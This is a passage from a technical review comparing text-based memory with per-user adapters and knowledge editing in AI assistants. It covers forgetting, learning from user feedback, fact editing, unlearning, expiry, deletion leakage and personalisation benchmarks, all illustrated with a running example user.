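This also bears on sparse memory fine-tuning. Some models have memory layers, large banks of trained numbers of which each input uses only a few. Sparse memory fine-tuning trains entries in such a bank and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. According to Wu, Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that this causes less forgetting than LoRA or training all the weights. Wu's results agree for the base model's knowledge, but they are a reason for caution about what the model learned later, because two new lessons may need to change the same weights even if each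 changes only a few. Ana's messages in March and September are both about her diet, so they are more likely to need the same weights than two facts picked at random.

### Learning from feedback every night

An adapter can also get worse by learning the wrong things. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models on their own work for up to a year. Each model had a frozen base with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights and one LoRA adapter. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, a program trained the adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Kongsilp ran this 127 times, with different judges, and calls each run a life.

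When the model judged its own attempts, it improved for a while and then declined. It also declined when Kongsilp tried adapters designed to protect old learning.

Using users' reactions instead brought a different problem, because people are often polite about failure. Kongsilp built a separate model to interpret the reactions. An early version took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version still mistook politely giving up for success, and three of the five lives that relied on it collapsed after learning from such cases on the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined and were no better than the models that judged themselves, because they had too few lessons, although most were still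 correct.

In another test, on customer-service tasks, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Across 97 two-week runs in the online shop, the larger the share of failures among these examples, the worse the model tended to perform by the end (rank correlation −0.81).

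None of this depends on interference between facts, and giving every user a separate adapter wouldn't prevent it. Suppose Ana thanks her assistant for a restaurant recommendation on Friday and finds the place closed on Saturday. If the adapter trains on Friday night, it learns to make more recommendations of that kind. These models were very small, and a larger one might judge its own work better, but it still couldn't learn from a user's reaction what the user doesn't yet know.

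### When a search stops finding an old entry

Adding an entry to external memory leaves the existing ones intact, but it can stop a search from finding them, because overlap between questions affects the search even though it doesn't affect writing to the store. This could happen with the two questions from the worked example if they belonged to the same user and a program searched for entries by similarity, using the same overlap as before. Say the user rewords the first question, which changes its vector from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). If the store holds only the first entry, the search returns it. Once the second entry, (0.6, 0.8), is added, the reworded question has an overlap of 0.8 with the right entry and 0.96 with the wrong one, so the search returns the wrong one.

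Li measured this effect by adding irrelevant facts to a store. With 34 facts, a search that returned three entries found everything needed for 62% of indirect questions. With 1,000 facts, it did so for 9%. This drop looks as severe as any forgetting in the tests of weights, but the set-up made retrieval difficult. The added facts came from other invented users, so the store contained facts about many people's doctors and favourite spices, while a real assistant would normally search only Ana's entries. Li also used a small search model.

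The effect on the answers was also milder. With the shared reasoning adapter, accuracy fell from 54% to 47%, so the model must have answered at least 38% of the questions correctly without having every fact that Li considered necessary. Li's table kept the same accuracy throughout, but it held only the user's own 34 facts and so was never tested with the larger collection.

Sometimes the model doesn't search its memory at all. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which its Claude models kept notes in files, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the results in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). In one test, a model answered questions about a database, learned the correct answer after each one, and could leave notes for later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so in nine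 out of ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and to test its guesses about earlier mistakes almost doubled its score. This means that much of what it had stored was of no use without those instructions.

### When old entries do harm

A store can also fail by keeping too much. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added entries scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. The obvious remedy, letting the latest entry override earlier ones, also scored 0.21. A store that still lists Ana as vegetarian could therefore be worse than an empty one, because with an empty store her assistant might at least ask what she eats.

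The person affected may not notice. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, which the rule excluded for months. Nothing looked like an error, because the only symptom was missing papers. This is one person's experience, but the rule was in plain text and the user had written it.

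The best-known result from Anthropic's experiments concerns the game *Pokémon Red*, where badges mark a player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and won four. 机器之心 puts the contrast in its headline. But Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model and might well have done better even with Sonnet's 413 files, so the result doesn't show that a shorter memory works better.

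Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character it met, and many of those records went out of date as the game moved on. It spent more and more of its time on the notes. At one point it began a fourth main folder and, over the next 17 steps, created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen would show anyway, such as how much money it had, and wrote down plans and rules it had tested.

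### Summaries and repeated rewriting

Leaving information out of memory can also be risky. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures in the database test, both lost most of the benefit of memory. This comparison is better controlled than the one with the game, because the model stayed the same and only the rule changed.

Summaries lose information in a similar way. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had Claude write a wiki about some 350,000 internal files from a software company it had bought, then scored its answers to 25 questions. Claude met at most 48% of the scoring criteria with the wiki alone, 53% when searching the original files, and 61% with both. The wiki evidently left out information that the questions needed, but it also helped Claude find information in the original files. Claude also did better with a wiki (87%) than with search alone (73%) on a set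 of questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents. Summaries of conversations are therefore more useful alongside the originals than in place of them.

Each time a model rewrites a summary, it may lose details. If a detail had a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, to take an illustrative figure, its chance of surviving 50 rewrites would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Details fade exponentially in the same way in an adapter built from a running state. A text store avoids this if each fact has its own entry and the manager leaves most entries unchanged, as managers usually do. A single profile that a model rewrites after every conversation is much more likely to lose details. For example, a rewrite might keep Ana's wish for short answers as "prefers concise replies" but drop the working hours.

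In another of Anthropic's experiments, several agents read a set of contracts and entered the terms in one shared table. They overwrote each other's entries and missed some clauses, and a report based on the table covered 41 of the 57 facts it should have. Coverage improved after Claude revised the instructions and one agent wrote a separate page for each contract, quoting the terms word for word. The contracts had interfered with each other much as users do in shared weights, and separate pages helped for the same reason that separate adapters do.

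An error in the notes can last as long as one in the weights. In one *Pokémon* game, Claude noted that a building near Mount Moon was on the east side of the mountain, when it was on the west. It therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain and walked away from it. It fell down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which Claude compares its notes with the full record of its earlier sessions. Claude corrected the note, and in the next game it crossed the mountain and reached the city.

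This compares only one game with the correction and one without, so it is little evidence of how often such repairs succeed. A repair also requires the original record. If a company keeps only the latest summary and deletes the conversations behind it, no one can later confirm that Ana meant her request for short answers to apply to working hours.

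## Whether a learned belief can be read, corrected and deleted

When Ana starts eating fish in September, what her assistant has stored about her diet becomes wrong. People who favour external memory are mostly right when they say, as they often do, that current systems make this easy to fix in text and close to impossible to fix in weights. But some of the difficulty with weights comes from methods that are still improving, and deleting something from a text store is harder than it looks.

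The table applies six operations to Ana's diet. The last column says whether better methods could make up for the adapter's disadvantage.

| Operation | External memory | Per-user adapter | Could better methods close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: find out what the assistant has stored about her diet | Open the entry | Ask many questions about food and infer the answer | Partly. Weights will never read like sentences, but researchers can measure some of their effects |
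| Correct: allow fish but still exclude meat | Rewrite one line | Edit the weights or train again, then check related answers | Probably. Newer editing methods already solve part of the problem |
| Delete one item: remove her diet but keep her wish for short answers | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | Retrain without the examples about food | Retraining works if someone kept the other examples. Quicker methods are unreliable so far |
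| Expire: stop using "vegetarian" once it no longer holds | Give the entry an end date | Let the weights that hold it decay | Largely. Choosing the date is hard in both cases |
| Roll back: undo September's change but keep October's | Restore the old line | Reload August's adapter, which loses October too, or retrain | Yes, for some kinds of edit |
| Trace: find the message behind a belief | Follow the entry's pointer to the conversation | Search the log of training examples | Doubtful, because every example changes the same weights |

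### What a readable entry tells Ana

Ana can read an entry and still not know whether the model will act on it. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) put a user's preference in the context, added several turns of unrelated conversation, and then asked a question to which the preference mattered. In one example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for restaurants in Thailand. Another model judged whether each reply showed any awareness of the preference, and by the eighth turn fewer than 20% of replies did.

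These were open models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and the preference appeared only once, at the start. An assistant that retrieves Ana's entry for every question would place it much closer to the question and should do better. Still, the preference stayed in the context as plain text, and someone who read it there would have expected the model to follow it.

### Editing a fact in the weights

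Knowledge editing is an attempt to change one fact in a model's weights, as one would rewrite a single line of external memory. The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads a name such as "United States", its internal state at the last token of the name acts as a key, k. The matrix returns the value Wk, which later layers use to produce facts about the country.

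To change a fact, the program first uses gradient updates to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then looks for a change to W that returns v for this key and disturbs a large sample of other keys, K₀, as little as possible. For a single fact, the solution is

Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The term v − Wk is the correction for this key. The rest of the formula determines how much the correction affects other keys, and C⁻¹ reduces its effect along directions that the protected keys use. In the earlier two-weight model, an edit that protected user A's question would have set the weights to (1, −2), which gives both users correct answers.

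MEMIT (2023) extends this to thousands of facts at once by minimising the total error on new and protected keys. AlphaEdit (2025) allows only changes that leave the protected values unchanged.

Huang and colleagues applied these methods to preferences. For the peanut allergy, the edit links the subject "restaurants" to the target "peanut-free". For Ana, it would link "dinner" to "fish but no meat". ROME worked well on direct questions but failed on reworded or indirect ones, such as what a keen hiker should do at the weekend. Huang and colleagues therefore edited in a cluster of related terms for each subject and target. Three terms gave most of the benefit. Edited models kept acknowledging preferences at a high rate through ten turns of conversation.

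That is an advantage over a preference stated once and then buried under later messages. However, Huang and colleagues did not compare editing with retrieval. They argue that their data set was too small for the comparison and that retrieved preferences also get buried in long conversations, but a program can largely avoid this by fetching the entry again for each question. They also found almost no damage to general abilities, but averaged this result over only five edits.

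A real user has many more preferences, and the edits can interfere with each other. *PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) limited this interference by selecting 200 representative answers from each of 30 survey respondents and editing only those into the model. The edited model correctly predicted 44.67% of the respondents' other answers, about the same as the best prompting method (44.60%). Editing and prompting together reached 47.00%.

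### Facts that follow from the corrected one

Once Ana's assistant has learned that she eats fish, it should also stop ruling out sushi restaurants. Edited models often fail to make such inferences. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who the head of state of that person's country is. After ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of such questions correctly, down from 54% with the original facts. The edited models could nearly always state the new fact.

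Shi traces the failure to where fine-tuning takes effect. The model starts using the person's country for the second step in its middle layers, but fine-tuning mostly changes its output at the end. Shi compared the internal state that represents the person's country with the model's states when it reads the names of the old and new countries. At layer 24 of 28, the state for the person's country was closer to the new country's state in 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before.

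The remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, h(d) is the edited model's internal state at the end of that description, and e(o) is the original model's internal state at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The term is zero when h(d) and e(o) match. A similar term keeps other people's countries unchanged. Adding both terms raised accuracy to 71%.

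The failure to update implied facts therefore looks like a fault in the training method rather than a limit of storing facts in weights. It may also matter less in practice, because Shi's models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. An assistant that reasons first could state the new fact and then work out what follows from it.

Researchers can also use Shi's measurement to read part of what training has done. It can show that a model still represents the old country internally while answering with the new one. But the researcher has to know which two countries to compare, so the measurement would not help Ana find out what her adapter contains.

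Deciding what a new fact implies isn't always simple either. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) found gaps of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on facts that supposedly follow from them. Their ROME results come from small GPT-2 models, which scored poorly even on the edited facts. In one of their examples, changing a woman's citizenship is supposed to change her husband's too, because spouses usually share one. A good model should not draw that conclusion, just as Ana's assistant should not have inferred from "fish" that she eats prawns.

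### What many edits do to a model

Editing methods that work for one fact can ruin a model after a thousand edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested methods by making 1,000 edits one after another and checking the answers under realistic conditions. One method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5% reliability, and the others averaged 9.3%.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters whether facts are edited together or one at a time. MEMIT can handle 10,000 facts if it edits them all together, but when they arrive one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Protecting earlier edits makes the growth logarithmic. Liu and colleagues found an update that, at every step, gives the same weights as editing all the facts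 so far together, and they prove that under certain conditions the growth then stays below a fixed limit.

With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 edits, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Collapse after many edits therefore seems avoidable. But after 10,000 edits the model kept its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated questions on one benchmark and 37.2% on another. Most of this damage occurred within the first 1,000 edits, when the figures were already down to 11.3% and 38.2%, and the method kept it from growing much afterwards.

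General tests can also miss damage that matters for an assistant with both edited weights and a text memory. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used a cautiously tuned LoRA to make 1,000 edits to a model, and the model's MMLU score did not change. The model then answered questions about unedited facts with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document in its context. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% before the edits to 47.1%. With 1,000 MEMIT edits instead, it fell to 45.4%.

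Ana is unlikely to need 1,000 edits, but the result is a warning to developers who combine the two kinds of memory, because training the weights could make the model worse at choosing between her March and September entries. Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, and that the usual measures of editing success did not detect the drop. Two of those three used published methods with their recommended settings.

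### Deleting one fact from an adapter

To delete everything an adapter contains, a developer only has to delete its file. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) uses this in its design. It keeps personal data out of all shared weights and gives each user a folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes, so a developer can remove a user by deleting their folder.

Removing Ana's diet while keeping her wish for short answers is much harder. The goal of unlearning is to reach the weights that training would have produced without certain data. If D is all the training data and D_f is the part to forget, the exact method is to start again and train on

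D_r = D \ D_f

which is everything else. *U-CAN* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calls this the gold standard but says it is often impractical to do for every request. It is much more practical for one person's adapter. At the speeds reported for *TSUBASA*, the system that pairs an adapter with text notes, retraining would take five to ten minutes. Missing data is a more likely obstacle. PLUM, for example, lets a developer throw a conversation away after training on it, and then there is nothing left to retrain on.

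Faster methods adjust the existing weights. The simplest reverses a gradient update:

θ ← θ − η ∇ log P(y | x)

This makes the unwanted answer y less probable. More careful methods also train on the data that the model should retain. The answer may disappear while much of the information behind it remains. Compressing the model sometimes brings the answer back.

Developers often compress models by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning changes the weight to 0.29, it still rounds to 0.3, so compression undoes the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) gives this as the reason small unlearning updates can be lost. The risk is greatest at 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 values.

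The evidence is mixed on how much removed content returns when a model is compressed. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression recovered up to 83% of it. In the paper's own tests, content returned with every gradient-based removal method, but the measured increase was only 0.06 to 0.07. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven removal methods on adapters and found that 4-bit compression restored content even in models that had passed an audit at full precision, while 8-bit compression did not. None of the seven methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

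The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) withstood compression better. In a test with books, 4-bit compression restored none of the unlearned material, but in a test with news articles it raised the model's score for knowledge of the removed material from about 19 to 29. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes changing fewer weights by larger amounts, so that each change survives rounding.

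A company could avoid this particular problem by leaving Ana's adapter uncompressed, since it is small. But the recovered content must have been in the weights all along, and anyone who obtained the file could compress it to recover that content. Retraining avoids this weakness because the new adapter never learns from the deleted examples.

Facts stored in weights are hard to remove mainly because they share weights with other facts. In a lookup table like the one Li used for personal facts, a developer can remove a fact by restoring the original numbers in its rows, as long as no other fact uses those rows.

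### Telling a memory what to ignore

If an assistant never stores a fact about a user, it doesn't have to delete it later. *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) describes a neural memory that lets users say in ordinary language what it should keep. The memory is a store of vectors that the model computes from each new document or conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. Bennett and colleagues trained the model to read an instruction together with the text, then tested it on both what it should have learned and what it should have ignored. For example, Ana could ask it to remember what she says about food and ignore what she says about her health.

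In the test on preferences, the instructions named topics that the model had never been told to learn in training. The model chose the reply that suited the user 93.6% of the time when it was supposed to remember the preference, and 6.1% of the time when it was supposed to ignore it. The best competing model, which was trained to work from the full text and the instructions in its context, scored 91.5% and 10.5%.

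In another of their tests, a rival method wrote text notes containing only what the instructions allowed. It left about 85% of the facts it was meant to ignore unchanged, compared with 77.4% for the neural memory. But the neural memory scored 95.8% on learning the facts it was meant to keep, compared with 70.0% for the better version of the text notes. Ana could read the notes to check that her health wasn't in them, but in the neural memory she would see only vectors.

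### Letting a fact expire

Some information should stop being used without anyone asking. The most detailed test of this for weights is *Some Memories Must Fade*, by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh at Samsung, which gives each fact in an adapter its own lifetime. The adapter has 32 columns of trainable numbers, and each fact goes into two of them. Between events, every column i shrinks:

B_i ← B_i · exp(−Δt / τ_i)

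where Δt is the number of days that have passed and τ_i sets the column's lifetime.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh generated 909 synthetic user histories, each covering about two to four years, and held back 15 users for testing. A system had to recall facts while they were valid and answer "Unknown" after they expired. The overall score is an average across five classes of fact, three of which appear here.

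| System | Overall | Lasting facts | Facts that changed | Very brief facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard continual-learning method | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Retrieval with an untrained memory manager | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Retrieval with a trained memory manager | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Adapter with managed lifetimes | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The standard methods, which are designed to keep everything they learn, almost never answered "Unknown" about an expired fact. The managed adapter fixed this and beat a retrieval system whose manager was untrained. When the retrieval manager was also trained, the adapter's lead shrank to almost nothing, well within the margin of error.

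For facts that changed, such as Ana's diet, the adapter and retrieval with a trained manager had similar scores but behaved in opposite ways. The adapter gave the current value 93% of the time while it was valid, but abstained only 21% of the time after it expired. Retrieval gave the current value only 30% of the time, but abstained 75% of the time after it expired. In a separate test, a contradicting value always replaced the old one after at least 40 training steps. However, each fact in that test was a sentence with one blank, such as a favourite fruit, so the test doesn't show whether an adapter can add fish to Ana's diet and still exclude meat.

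The adapter also recalled only 34% of lasting facts while they were still true, partly because two facts can share a column. If a short-lived fact arrives later, its lifetime replaces that of the lasting fact, and both fade together. Giving lasting facts their own columns raised recall to 75%, but the system then abstained on only 27% of expired facts.

Much of the difficulty is knowing how long a fact will stay true. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh supplied the true lifetimes, retrieval scored 0.64 with the same small base model and 0.82 with a much larger one. The adapter scored 0.65 when its manager received similar information. A text store can easily act on an expiry date, but someone has to choose the date. Ana, for example, didn't know in March that she would be eating fish by September.

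Expiry also differs from deletion. The decay formula multiplies a whole column by one number, so anyone with the adapter and the dates could divide by that number and restore the column, unless the program has since written another fact there. Text stores have an equivalent weakness because, according to *Always-On Agents*, most systems that "forget" old entries only lower their ranking, so the right search can still find them.

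### Undoing a change and finding its source

A text store can keep old versions with Git. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes another way, a system called Kumiho that never alters old revisions and marks the current one with a label. Keeping old versions makes deletion harder, because "Is vegetarian" stays in the history after Ana's current entry is deleted.

Reloading an older adapter loses everything learned since, but knowledge editing allows something more precise. In the method by Liu and colleagues, the total change to the weights is Δ = BA⁻¹, where

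A = λ₁ Σ k_i k_iᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁ Σ r_i k_iᵀ

The sums run over all the edits, r_i is the correction that edit i required, and the λs set how much weight to give new and protected facts. A developer could therefore subtract September's terms from both sums and recompute Δ, which would give exactly the weights that the other edits would have produced alone. This works if the edits are confined to one layer and each edit's key and correction stay fixed. The developer would also need a record of every edit, which amounts to an external memory of what is in the weights.

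Someone can follow a text entry's pointer to its source, and can test whether the entry affects an answer by removing it from the context and asking the question again. The equivalent test for an adapter is to retrain it without the suspect example. A log can list every example the adapter was trained on, but all the examples changed the same weights, so an answer may depend a little on many of them.

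### What deletion leaves in a text store

If Ana deletes everything about her diet, current deletion controls don't remove what the model derived from her messages in other conversations, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). The European right to erasure covers personal data in general, but a company can erase only the copies it can find.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information remains after a deletion. In their example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant saves it as a fact and in a daily summary, and later uses the summary to write a profile entry. Deleting Alice's message leaves the fact, summary and profile entry in place, along with any copies in backups and unused parts of the database. They also found that one version of the memory system Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into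 a history table.

Researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. Someone with access to all the files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each item with its own key and destroying the deleted message's key reduced this only to 67, because the summaries had separate keys.

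They solve this by calculating each derived entry's key from the keys of everything the model had in its context when it wrote the entry. Destroying the key to one message then makes every summary and fact that could have come from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. With this system, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered.

The cost is that it also destroys entries that had nothing to do with the secret. If a model wrote an entry with f messages in its context, and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the entry survives with probability

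(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages destroys about 63% of entries if each was written with 100 messages in the context, and about 4% if each was written with four. In the experiment, the losses were 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions and 3.8% for facts written from four messages at a time. Deleting Ana's March message could therefore also remove a summary that mentions her wish for short answers, and the program would have to rewrite that summary from the remaining conversations.

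Even a complete deletion of this kind leaves messages that reveal the fact indirectly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*MemCut*, 2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together imply each one. After they deleted the message that stated a secret and everything derived from it, a model given the related messages still in the store could work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the system. Deleting ten more messages, which a model chose from search results, left 39% to 76% recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to hide any one secret.

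The assistant's own answers made deletion look more successful than it was. In the simplest store, which keeps every message word for word, the assistant could answer only 8% to 11% of the questions after the extra deletions, because its search missed the remaining evidence. When a model was given that evidence directly, it answered 41% to 46%.

The researchers designed these secrets to leave traces in other records, so ordinary facts may be easier to remove. But a diet also leaves such traces, and Ana's store might still contain a request for lentil recipes, a complaint about prawns and a booking at a fish restaurant in Porto. Retraining an adapter without her messages about being vegetarian would not solve this, because the recipes and the booking would still be among its training examples.

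## Which approach personalises better

Several studies have compared storing what a model learns about a user as text with storing it in weights, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, retrieval improved the answers about fourteen times as much as per-user adapters did. In another, a system that turns a user's history into an adapter beat every text memory in the comparison by at least 11 percentage points. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each method was given, such as the length of the history, the training and the instructions.

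### Retrieval and adapters on seven tasks

LaMP is a benchmark for personalisation built from real people's past writing and choices. Tan and colleagues tested One PEFT Per User on six of LaMP's seven tasks, including predicting star ratings and writing headlines, but not on the seventh, writing email subject lines.

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025; first posted in 2024) used LaMP to compare the two approaches on a model with 11 billion weights. The model was given either four items from a user's history or an adapter trained on all of it. Compared with no personalisation, retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average and adapters improved them by 1.07%. Combining the two improved them by 15.98%, which the paper reports as only 0.44% better than retrieval alone.

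Part of retrieval's lead came from a good search method. The 14.92% gain came from a system that chooses among several search methods for each request. With ordinary keyword search, the paper's scores work out to an average gain of about 8%. That is still far ahead of the adapters, so the search method doesn't explain why they did so badly.

The model's lack of training on the tasks explains some of it. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani allowed no training on other people's data, whereas Tan and colleagues first trained their base model on each task with other people's examples. The difference is clearest in the task of predicting which of two papers a researcher would cite. Salemi and Zamani's base model got 50.2% right, which is about chance. A researcher's profile contains only titles and abstracts, so they trained each adapter to write an abstract from a title rather than to choose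 citations, and accuracy rose to 50.6% at best. Tan and colleagues' base model scored 65.9% before personalisation, and their adapters raised that to 68.3%.

The length of a user's history matters too. Tan and colleagues' adapters predicted star ratings better than retrieval did, but in Salemi and Zamani's study adapters cut the average error by only 2%, while retrieval cut it by 14%. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues picked the users with the longest histories, who averaged 960 reviews each, while Salemi and Zamani's users averaged 185.

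Salemi and Zamani's analysis supports this explanation. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories. Across all the tasks, retrieval was less likely to help those users, probably because the search had more irrelevant items to sort through. But the analysis counts each user only as better or worse off, so it doesn't show how long a history has to be before an adapter works better.

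More history also doesn't help if someone else wrote it. Academic paper titles were an exception to the pattern, and Salemi and Zamani examined the 18 cases in which an adapter made the results worse. In 17 of them, the user was not the main author of most papers in the profile, so the adapter had learned largely from co-authors' writing.

Adapters helped most on the email task. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails come from a private collection, while the base model had probably seen text like the data in the other tasks during its original training. If so, results on public benchmarks understate what an adapter could learn from Ana's private messages. But retrieval also did unusually well on emails, with a gain of 29%, so private data may make any kind of personalisation more useful.

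### Testing style and facts separately

An average over seven tasks doesn't show whether a memory is good at one thing and bad at another. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested style and factual recall separately, comparing a per-user adapter with retrieval of the five most relevant passages from the user's history, mostly on a model with 4 billion weights. The tests of facts used 50 synthetic users, and the test of style used 50 real authors from WritingPrompts, an online collection of short stories. The paper's summary incorrectly presents the results as coming from the same 50 users.

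For the style test, Deng trained an adapter on each author's stories, holding back five, and measured the probability each system assigned to the last hundred characters of those five. The adapter raised the average log-probability per token by 0.473 over the base model, making each token of the author's real ending about 60% more probable on average (e^0.473 ≈ 1.6). The increase was about 6% with retrieval and about 8% with the author's full history in the context. The adapter did better than retrieval for all 50 authors.

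This is the best evidence so far that weights can convey a writing style better than text can, but it has weaknesses. The adapter may have learned how stories in this collection usually read, as well as how one author writes. Testing with a different author's adapter would show how much of the gain came from learning the individual author's style. The improvement was also less clear when judges compared the endings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's endings in about 60% of 750 comparisons, while Amazon's Nova Premier chose those written with retrieval, by 54% to 46%. The only human judge was Deng, who chose the adapter's endings in 23 of 29 cases.

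Most seriously, the adapter's lead over retrieval fell from 0.413 to 0.003 on another model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which is indistinguishable from zero. Deng offers several explanations. Llama was already better at predicting these stories, so it had less to gain, and its more intensive training to follow instructions may have made its style harder to change. The training settings had also been tuned for the smaller model. Until someone finds out which of these explains the result, a developer can't assume that an adapter will capture Ana's style on whatever model the company uses.

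### Knowing what the user never said

If Ana has never mentioned a nut allergy and asks whether she has, the model should say no. Deng asked 12 questions about each synthetic user, half about facts in the user's history and half about plausible facts that weren't in it. Deng instructed the retrieval system to answer "no, we have not discussed that" if the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The adapter had no such instruction at first, so Deng tested it again with a similar one.

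The paper gives two sets of figures for how often the adapter recalled stated facts, a higher set in its main results table and a lower set in an appendix. The lower figure for the adapter without the instruction also appears in the introduction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it is high only if both rates are high.

| System | Stated facts recalled | Abstained on unstated facts | Combined score |
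|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no history | 3.3% | 9.7% | 0.050 |
| Retrieval with instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% | 0.521 |
| Adapter | 73.7% or 56.3% | 8.7% | 0.156 or 0.150 |
| Adapter with instruction | 70.7% or 42.0% | 53.3% | 0.611 or 0.470 |

Without the instruction, the adapter invented an answer to most questions about things the user had never mentioned. Adding the one-sentence instruction closed about half of the gap with retrieval. The adapter then does better or worse than retrieval overall, depending on which set of figures is right.

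Retrieval's 99.0% also looks less impressive next to its recall of 35.3%, since a system that always replied "we have not discussed that" would abstain correctly every time and recall nothing. The recall was probably low because the instruction made the model too ready to say no even when the facts were in its context, rather than because the search failed. According to the appendix, each history was only about 3,000 characters long, so five passages of 256 tokens should have covered all of it.

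Deng attributes the adapter's failure to abstain to storing facts in weights, but the training is at least as likely a cause. The failure did reappear on Llama, where the adapter abstained on only 3.0% of questions about unstated facts without the instruction and about 18% with it. But Deng's adapters learned only from questions that had an answer in the user's history, so their training included no examples of abstaining. Magister and colleagues largely fixed the same problem in PLUM by adding questions to which the answer was no. Deng didn't try this, so the results show what happens to an adapter trained without such examples.

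One of Deng's experiments suggests a trade-off between recall and abstention inside an adapter. When Deng removed the adapter's changes to one group of attention weights in the upper layers, correct abstention on questions about unstated facts rose by 33 percentage points, but recall of stated facts fell by 20 points. The removed changes seem to have made the model more likely to answer, whether or not the relevant fact had been stated.

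Deng also trained a small classifier to choose which of the two systems should answer each question, from its wording alone. On 20 held-out users, this scored 0.660, compared with 0.479 for retrieval alone and 0.105 for the adapter alone. The gain is weaker evidence for combining the systems than it appears, because the wording of the test questions must give away much about whether they concern a stated or an unstated fact. A classifier of the same kind, with no information about the user, classified questions this way with 89% accuracy. Ana's question about a nut allergy would read the same whether or not she had mentioned one, so its wording would not show which system to use.

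### A result on real ratings that doesn't add up

Deng's adapters did badly when moved from synthetic users to LaMP's real product reviews. They were trained on about five reviews per person, then used to predict the star rating of a new review. They were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always guessing five stars. In a fifth of cases, the model didn't reply with a single number from one to five, and sometimes it carried on writing a review in the user's style.

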